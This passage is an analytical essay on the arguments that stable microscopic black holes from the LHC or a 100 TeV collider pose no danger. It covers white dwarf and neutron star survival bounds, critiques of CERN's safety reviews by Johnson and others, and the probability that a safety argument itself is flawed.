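A white dwarf with the Sun's mass provides 13, one with 1.1 solar masses 21, and one with 1.2 solar masses 38. That is plenty in five and six dimensions. In seven, a star of 1.1 solar masses only just stops a 14 TeV hole, and the uncertainty in the star's structure alone is about 10 percent. For this case, Giddings and Mangano assumed that a hole weighs at least three times M_D and used the largest M_D this allows, 4.7 TeV for a 14 TeV hole. At that value, the hole would take more than 80 billion years to grow in the Earth, so this case doesn't need to be excluded. The seven-dimensional holes that could grow in less than 20 billion years include much lighter ones, which any white dwarf of the Sun's mass would stop easily.

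Only black holes that pass near a white dwarf's center cross enough matter to stop, so the star traps about 10 percent of black holes in six dimensions and 2 percent in seven. Even if the cosmic rays that produce them were all iron nuclei, more than 5,000 would accumulate in ten million years, and one is enough to destroy the star.

A trapped hole grows much faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth because the matter is much denser. In the Newtonian stage it grows about 19,000 times faster, so growth that takes five billion years in the Earth takes about 260,000 years in a white dwarf. For the stage just before that, Giddings and Mangano used the smallest plausible capture radius instead of the largest. Their upper limits on the growth time are still only decades for six dimensions with M_D = 1 TeV, and 80 million years for seven dimensions with M_D = 4.7 TeV. For warped models with a crossover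 radius of at least 15 Å, they found about 5 million years.

Astronomers know of white dwarfs much older than this. Giddings and Mangano list eight with suitable masses and weak enough magnetic fields. The youngest are about 100 million years old, and WD 1236-495, with 1.1 solar masses, is at least a billion years old. The survival of these stars excludes stable black holes for any crossover radius above about 15 Å. Growth in the Earth is too slow below 200 Å, so the two arguments overlap between about 15 and 200 Å and together cover every crossover radius.

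Giddings and Mangano also sketched a version of the argument that avoids the magnetic-field problem. A cosmic ray can hit a gas atom in interstellar space and make a neutral black hole, which then flies into a star unaffected by the star's magnetic field. This happens about 7,000 times less often than a direct hit on the star's surface. They still estimated that Sirius B, a white dwarf of one solar mass that is about 120 million years old, would not have survived if stable black holes existed in five or six dimensions.

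### Whether radiation could slow the growth

The white-dwarf argument would be weaker if something slowed the black hole's growth. Matter heats up as it falls toward the hole, and the light it gives off pushes against the matter behind it. When this push balances gravity, the hole is growing as fast as it can, at a rate called the Eddington limit. This limit would add to the safety margin for the Earth, but it could also let a white dwarf survive with a black hole inside.

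Giddings and Mangano found no sign that the Eddington limit would apply. In a white dwarf, light exerts about a millionth of the pressure that matter does, and the matter is so opaque that, once the hole is past its earliest stages, the inflow drags the light in. They could not completely exclude some other process that would have the same effect as the limit. But if the holes did reach the limit, their light would exceed 1 percent of the Sun's once the Bondi radii of all the holes in a star added up to about 60 centimeters. White dwarfs typically lose heat at about that rate, so the star would not cool as astronomers observe.

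### Neutron stars

White dwarfs cannot stop the heaviest holes if there are eight or more dimensions. In these cases, a hole would grow so slowly inside the Earth that the safety argument does not need another test, but neutron stars provide one. They are dense enough to slow a hole from nearly the speed of light within about a tenth of a millimeter.

It is difficult to get black holes into neutron stars because even the weakest known neutron-star magnetic fields, around 10⁸ gauss, reduce the energy of most incoming protons to about that of the LHC. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at neutron stars that orbit close to another star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make neutral black holes, some of which would travel into the neutron star. A companion that covers 0.2 percent of the neutron star's sky for a billion years has the same effect as one that covers the whole sky for two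 million years. If a tenth of the cosmic rays are protons, about ten black holes of 14 TeV would reach the neutron star over the billion years in eight dimensions, and more would in higher dimensions. They would consume the star within about ten million years.

This margin is small and would vanish if cosmic rays were almost entirely heavy nuclei. High-energy neutrinos would produce far more black holes, because magnetic fields do not affect them. Using a deliberately low estimate of the number of neutrinos, Giddings and Mangano calculated that they would produce at least 4,500 black holes per million years on a single neutron star. But no experiment had detected neutrinos at the energies required, so Giddings and Mangano did not treat this result as certain.

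### What the argument implies for models without extra dimensions

Giddings and Mangano wrote their paper for models with extra dimensions, but their growth calculation depends on only a few properties of gravity. Gravity must become strong at about 10⁻¹⁹ meters and follow Newton's law beyond some crossover radius, while the other forces behave normally. They noted that their flat and warped examples represent a very wide class of such force laws. They did not apply the result to four-dimensional models, so what follows is an inference from their equations.

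The crossover is at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters in both Calmet and colleagues' model with hidden particle species and Dvali and Redi's version with equally distant copies of the Standard Model. This distance is far smaller than an atom, so a trapped hole would have to grow from subatomic size under ordinary gravity, as it would with eight or more dimensions. That growth would take at least 300 billion years, so evidence from white dwarfs would not be needed.

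In Dvali's other arrangement, where the copies have near and distant neighbors, the crossover can be as large as a micrometer, or 10,000 Å. By the approximate formula above, a stable hole could then consume the Earth in about 120 million years, and the safety argument would depend on white dwarfs. That argument should still hold if cosmic rays make these holes, and stars stop them, about as readily as in a model with two or three extra dimensions, but nobody seems to have done that calculation.

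Even a stable black hole would therefore be dangerous only if the strong gravity at a TeV also reached more than a hundred times the width of an atom. This usually means large extra dimensions or something that closely mimics them.

### Plaga's metastable holes

In August 2008 the physicist Rainer Plaga argued that Giddings and Mangano had missed a possibility between prompt evaporation and perfect stability. He used Casadio and Harms's warped model, in which a small hole can last for decades. In his scenario, a trapped hole soon takes in matter at the Eddington limit while giving off Hawking radiation. This radiation could harm the surroundings long before the hole consumed much of the Earth. Plaga argued that existing observations of stars would not reveal such holes, so the survival of white dwarfs would not exclude them.

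Giddings and Mangano replied the same month that the scenario was inconsistent. In 2009, Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had used, and Sergio Fabi calculated growth and evaporation together. They found the largest mass a hole could reach for different sizes of the departure from Newton's law, and argued against catastrophic growth at the LHC. The scenario also assumes that the hole has a long lifetime, so the objections to that assumption apply to it too.

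Koch and colleagues, who had discussed the problem with Plaga, considered a related case, a hole that radiates only while it is charged. It would neutralize itself at once and then grow without electric forces to slow it down. They tested this with two simple growth laws. In the first, the hole absorbs part of every proton or neutron it passes through, because the strong nuclear force drags in the rest once the hole catches a quark. In the second, it absorbs only what its surface sweeps up. Under the first law, even the Sun would stop holes made by cosmic rays. Under the second, red dwarfs would stop them if there is one extra dimension, and white dwarfs would if there are two to six.

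They also covered holes that radiate weakly. If each emitted particle carries less energy than the mass of an electron, the hole cannot shed charge by radiating, since the electron is the lightest charged particle. If each carries more, the hole must emit so rarely that it stays charged much of the time; otherwise it would lose mass faster than it gained it. In both cases, electric forces would stop the cosmic-ray holes inside the Earth or the Sun.

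These estimates are much rougher than Giddings and Mangano's because they use average densities for the stars, and the second growth law omits the return to Newton's law at large distances. Koch and colleagues also present the slowing of a hole by its own growing mass as missing from the earlier paper, but Giddings and Mangano's stopping formulas include it. Their paper is more useful for its coverage of weakly radiating holes than as an independent check of the numbers.

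### A 100 TeV collider

The argument has to be repeated for any more powerful collider, because heavier black holes are produced less often by cosmic rays and are harder to stop. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this for a proposed 100 TeV collider in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. They focused on six total dimensions because growth in the Earth is too slow with seven or more, and a five-dimensional model with fast growth needs fine tuning.

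They also improved the estimate of how many holes the Earth would trap. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that every hole has the lowest possible mass, but a heavier hole can have more momentum and still be slow enough for the Earth to trap it. In the six-dimensional case, that assumption would leave out 30 to 50 percent of the trapped holes.

For charged holes, the result is as clear as it was for the LHC. A white dwarf stops them at any energy, and even if M_D is 14 TeV, cosmic-ray protons would produce about 66,000 of them in a billion years. If M_D is higher, the collider could not make holes. This assumes that a hole weighs at least five times M_D, or 70 TeV, and that at least 30 percent of the collision energy escapes.

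Neutral holes are harder to exclude. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses would have stopped at least one such hole in a billion years only if M_D is below 7.3 TeV. Above that value, cosmic rays still make holes, but the holes move too fast for the star to stop. Knowing the composition of the cosmic rays better would hardly help, since the limit would rise only to 7.4 TeV even if they were all protons. Neutron stars could stop the holes, but their magnetic fields keep out the cosmic rays. Cosmic rays can also make holes by hitting the thin gas between galaxies. For holes that form this way and then enter a neutron star, the limit is between 4.1 and 5.4 TeV, depending on the share of protons in the cosmic rays.

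The study therefore left a gap for neutral, stable holes in six dimensions if M_D is between 7.3 and 14 TeV. A trapped hole in this range would take at least about three million years to consume the Earth. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggested two ways to close the gap. One is to detect neutrinos above 10⁸ GeV, which would make holes directly on neutron stars. The other is to find old neutron stars in the dense gas near the center of the Milky Way, where cosmic rays have many more targets.

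Later evidence on M_D appears to close the gap in a different way. With two flat extra dimensions, supernova 1987A puts M_D above 38 TeV, so a 100 TeV collider could not make black holes that weigh at least five times M_D. Moderate warping would probably not reopen the gap. If the crossover radius is larger than 200 Å, the lightest massive gravitons have masses of at most about a hundred electronvolts, and a supernova core with thermal energies of tens of millions of electronvolts would emit them in great numbers.

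## How the safety reviews changed after 2001, and what critics said

Between 1999 and 2008, official reviews twice changed their main reason for calling collider black holes harmless. In 1999 the reason was that accelerators could not make them, and in 2003 that they would evaporate. By 2008 it was that even stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that still exist. Johnson, a law professor, sees these changes as a series of retreats, while CERN's scientific advisers describe them as added layers of safety. The disagreement matters because few people can check a calculation of how fast a black hole would grow inside a white dwarf, so most have to decide how far to trust the physicists who did it.

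### The 2003 report

By June 2002, CERN's director-general had asked six physicists to study the safety of the LHC's heavy-ion collisions, which use lead nuclei instead of protons. They wrote a 14-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Five of them worked at universities and institutes in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany, and the sixth, Peter Sonderegger, worked at CERN. CERN has called the group independent, but Johnson questions this because Sonderegger worked there.

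In the passages Johnson quotes, the group accepted that theories with extra dimensions called for a "new examination of potential hazards", and that under these theories the LHC would make black holes. It concluded that this "does not present a conceivable risk" because the holes would rapidly decay by thermal radiation.

The conclusion therefore depended on Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate. Soon afterward, William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, who had worked out when Hawking's result would hold despite unknown short-distance physics, wrote that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Walter Wagner, whose letter had helped start the 1999 alarm, used their paper to challenge CERN's assurances. Unruh told *The New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. In the summary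 of a 2007 talk, he called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" but the effect "almost certainly right".

### The 2008 report and its reviewers

As the LHC neared completion, CERN's management asked John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann to update the 2003 report. Johnson writes that all five belonged to CERN's theory division. The revised version of their report lists Tkachev only at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow, although the first version also gave him a CERN affiliation.

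The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* still begins its case against stable black holes by arguing that if quarks and gluons can merge into a hole, the hole can decay back into them. It adds that physicists broadly agree Hawking radiation occurs. It also considers holes that form in pairs with opposite values of some new conserved charge. The lightest such hole would be stable, but it would immediately radiate away any ordinary matter it absorbed, so it could not grow.

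The group then asked what would happen if all this were wrong, relying on Giddings and Mangano's calculations of how black holes would grow in the Earth and on the survival of dense stars. They concluded that stable, neutral holes were "excluded by all known theoretical frameworks" and that, even if they existed, the evidence from stars or the holes' slow growth would rule out any danger.

A panel of five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee examined the report and Giddings and Mangano's paper. They were Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. 't Hooft is a Nobel laureate, and Webber had written about whether light black holes would live long enough to behave thermally. CERN (2008) said the full committee of 20 external scientists unanimously agreed with the panel.

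The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* (LSAG is the LHC Safety Assessment Group, whose five members wrote the 2008 report) lists what a disaster would require, including that gravity become strong within the LHC's energy range. The committee considered this "possible only if extra spatial dimensions with very peculiar properties do exist". That claim is too strong, because Dvali and others had already proposed models in which many particle species, rather than extra dimensions, make gravity strong at these energies. The mistake probably does not affect the safety conclusion, since the growth of a trapped black hole depends on how gravity varies with distance, not on why it varies that way.

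The wording became more confident with each document. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group "no conceivable danger", and the committee a "safety proof" that excluded any possibility of danger. CERN's director-general, Robert Aymar, then called any suggestion of a risk "pure fiction". Johnson correctly objects that the evidence had not changed between these statements.

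CERN's public statement also simplified the science. In it, chief scientific officer Jos Engelen said that nature had already carried out about 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth, "and the planet still exists". This leaves out neutral black holes, which would pass straight through the Earth if cosmic rays made them. The safety group had made the same argument but also explained the difference in speed between black holes made by cosmic rays and those made at the LHC.

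### Johnson's criticism of the reviews

Johnson charts each safety argument, the theory that undermined it, and what happened to the argument. He marks the 1999 and 2003 arguments as "abandoned". For the 2008 argument, he puts question marks in the columns for the undermining theory and the outcome.

He is right about 1999, since the confidence expressed then about future accelerators lasted only two years, but wrong about 2003. The 2008 report still argues that black holes would decay, though its conclusion no longer depends on this. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee may have encouraged his reading by writing of "replacing" theoretical concepts with observations, although the same sentence also described adding layers of safety.

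Johnson also accuses the committee of misdescribing Giddings and Mangano's work by citing the Sun as evidence. But Giddings and Mangano did use the Sun to rule out danger from charged black holes.

Johnson's second objection is that the experts had a stake in the answer. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he points out that about half the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research, and that most of the others know them. Mangano co-wrote the main calculation and belonged to the group that relied on it. Giddings was not working for CERN at the time, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position. In 2010 Ellis told an interviewer that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson takes this as a sign that the authors were working toward a fixed result. But Ellis also explained that the cosmic-ray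 argument had always answered new speculations, and that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate that the safety arguments were valid.

There is better evidence that CERN managed how its staff spoke about risk. Engelen told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN officials had been instructed to say that the probability of a disaster was zero, not very small. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who helped develop the ADD model, told *The New York Times* that there was also a minuscule chance that the LHC would produce dragons that might eat us. In quantum mechanics, almost anything has some tiny probability. But Johnson replies that no critic had relied on a chance of that kind. Critics were concerned that existing theories allowed black holes at the LHC and that the arguments that these would be harmless might be wrong.

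Ellis also told CERN staff in August 2008 that within a few weeks of start-up "we will know that LSAG was right". Johnson notes that this cannot be correct, because a stable hole would grow unnoticed for a very long time. Even in the fastest cases Giddings and Mangano calculated for the Earth, growth takes far longer than recorded history. The LHC's years of operation without a disaster are therefore not evidence that it has made no stable holes.

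Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days to the physicist Rainer Plaga's scenario of long-lived black holes, but they did not then answer his second criticism, which was of their assumption that a hole weighs at least three times the fundamental Planck scale, M_D. Plaga argued that lighter holes might also form, that nobody could reliably predict their behavior, and that they might pass through white dwarfs without stopping. Later evidence has made this objection less important. With two flat extra dimensions, observations of supernova 1987A put M_D far above the LHC's collision energy, and with three or more, a trapped hole would grow too slowly to be dangerous. At most, the objection still matters for some finely tuned warped models.

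### Lawsuits and the role of courts

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC, arguing that the US government had helped fund it without preparing an environmental impact statement. The court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because treaties give CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request without giving reasons. When Johnson wrote in 2009, a German case was still under appeal and no court had ruled on the physics.

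Johnson doubts that a judge could assess the physics directly. Ellis thought that Giddings and Mangano's paper might be too difficult even for physicists from other fields. Johnson also argues that expert witnesses would not settle the matter, because each would fear for either their career or their life.

Cost-benefit analysis does not help much, because the answer depends on guesses. The American judge Richard Posner had tried it for RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, when considering a different disaster scenario. He put the cost of human extinction at $500 trillion after discounting and its probability at one in a million over ten years, and got a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the assumed benefit from $250 million to $350 million a year, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He appears to have left out Posner's doubling of the total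 to allow for future lives. Restoring it reduces the gain to about $950 million.

Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine the people and the process. They could ask how new the theory is, how many steps the argument has, whether the authors have a stake in it, and whether their institution encourages dissent. He adds that a simple argument leaves less room for bias than a complicated one that requires many judgments. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he applies the same approach to US government experiments, including RHIC, and argues that agencies are likely to misjudge the risks of their own work and that generalist judges "may have surprising advantages".

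Such questions could help a judge decide how much outside review to require, but they cannot show whether a white dwarf would stop a black hole. Johnson called his own preliminary assessment "unpromising for CERN", though he considered a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Johnson draws on an argument that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made in 2008. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their result holds only if their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

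P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

When the calculated risk is extremely small, the second term can be much larger than the first. In a 2008 talk at Oxford, Mangano put the probability that a suitable white dwarf would have survived, if the LHC could make dangerous holes, at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. This is not the probability of a disaster, but it can stand in for the calculated risk in an example. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. Then

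P(X) = 10⁻⁴⁰ × 0.99 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The result is one in a million, and would be the same if the calculated risk were 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻⁴⁰. Lisa Randall, who helped develop the warped model and considers the LHC safe, made a similar point in a 2011 book. She wrote that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater. Even a one-in-a-million risk might matter, because Johnson treats a 1 in 10,000 risk to the whole human population as equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. By the same method, one in a million is equivalent to about 8,000.

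Nobody can measure the probability that this argument is wrong, so Ord and his colleagues used error rates from other fields. Johnson cites their figures of 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers in a medical database and statistical errors in about 11 percent of the papers in a study of two leading journals. The second rate is more than 1,000 times the first, and the two measure different things. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, and a statistical error often leaves a paper's conclusion intact.

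Examples from collider physics may be more relevant. The 1999 review's harmless error of eleven orders of magnitude remained in the revised paper. In 2007 an LHC magnet built by the Fermilab laboratory failed explosively during a test because its designers had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces", in the words of Fermilab's director, whom Johnson quotes. Four engineering reviews had missed the problem.

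The other uncertain number is the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Johnson accepts that a flawed argument would not make the LHC dangerous. All five conditions for a disaster would still have to hold. The 1 in 10,000 in the example could come from a 1 in 10 chance that gravity is strong enough and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hole does not decay. The 1 in 10 is within the range of odds that other theorists gave Giddings in 2001, but the 1 in 1,000 is a guess.

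### How independent the arguments are

Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if an error in one argument does not make an error in another more likely. One can use this condition to test the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's statement that the 2008 work added "further layers of safety" to the earlier ones.

The argument that black holes would decay and the argument based on their growth and the survival of stars have largely separate premises. The first depends on how quantum mechanics applies to an object about 10⁻¹⁹ meters across. The second assumes that the hole does not decay, and uses the pull of gravity at larger distances, the number of cosmic rays and the ages of stars. The survival of white dwarfs would therefore still be evidence of safety if Hawking was wrong. The two arguments for decay overlap more, because both assume that quantum mechanics applies to black holes, but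 the more general one does not need Hawking's calculation.

The growth calculation and the white-dwarf argument mostly do not back each other up. They overlap only when the crossover radius is between about 15 and 200 Å. Outside that range only one of them applies, so an error in it could leave a gap. They also share formulas, but an error in the growth rate would partly cancel out, since holes that grew faster in the Earth than calculated would probably destroy white dwarfs faster too.

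Johnson points out that Giddings and Mangano took their data on five of their eight white dwarfs from a single 2007 paper, and that the astronomers might have been more careful if they had known a safety case would depend on their work. An error in that paper would still leave three stars, and one suitable star is enough to test a given model. Since the astronomers did not know how others would use their measurements, a wish to see the LHC run is also unlikely to have influenced them, which partly answers the objection about experts with a stake in the outcome.

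The arguments overlap most in who made them. Giddings predicted the black holes, argued that they would evaporate and helped calculate what would happen if they did not. The same committee reviewed both the calculation and the report based on it. An assumption that all these physicists shared could have gone unnoticed at every stage. Later work by Sokolov and Pshirkov provides some check. They found that the original method undercounted the black holes that the Earth would trap, but this did not affect the 2008 conclusion, which already assumed that at least one would be trapped.

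The measurements of M_D provide a further argument, based on different evidence and made mostly by different people. For flat extra dimensions, they partly restore the 1999 claim that the collider cannot make black holes, this time supported by observations at short distances and high energies. They do less to exclude black holes in warped models.

### Colliders beyond the LHC

The CERN Scientific Policy Committee did not extend its conclusion about black holes to every future machine. It wrote that the white-dwarf argument "would need further work" for colliders of much higher energy. The neutron-star argument could cover them, but it depended on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that still needed to be confirmed.

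This matters for the Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, which could eventually collide protons at around 100 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that white dwarfs could not exclude every dangerous case at that energy. In the remaining cases, the supernova limits on M_D appear to show that the collider could not make the black holes, but they do not show that the holes would be harmless. A safety review would therefore depend partly on the same kind of claim as the 1999 review, and would need to state which models of gravity the limits cover.
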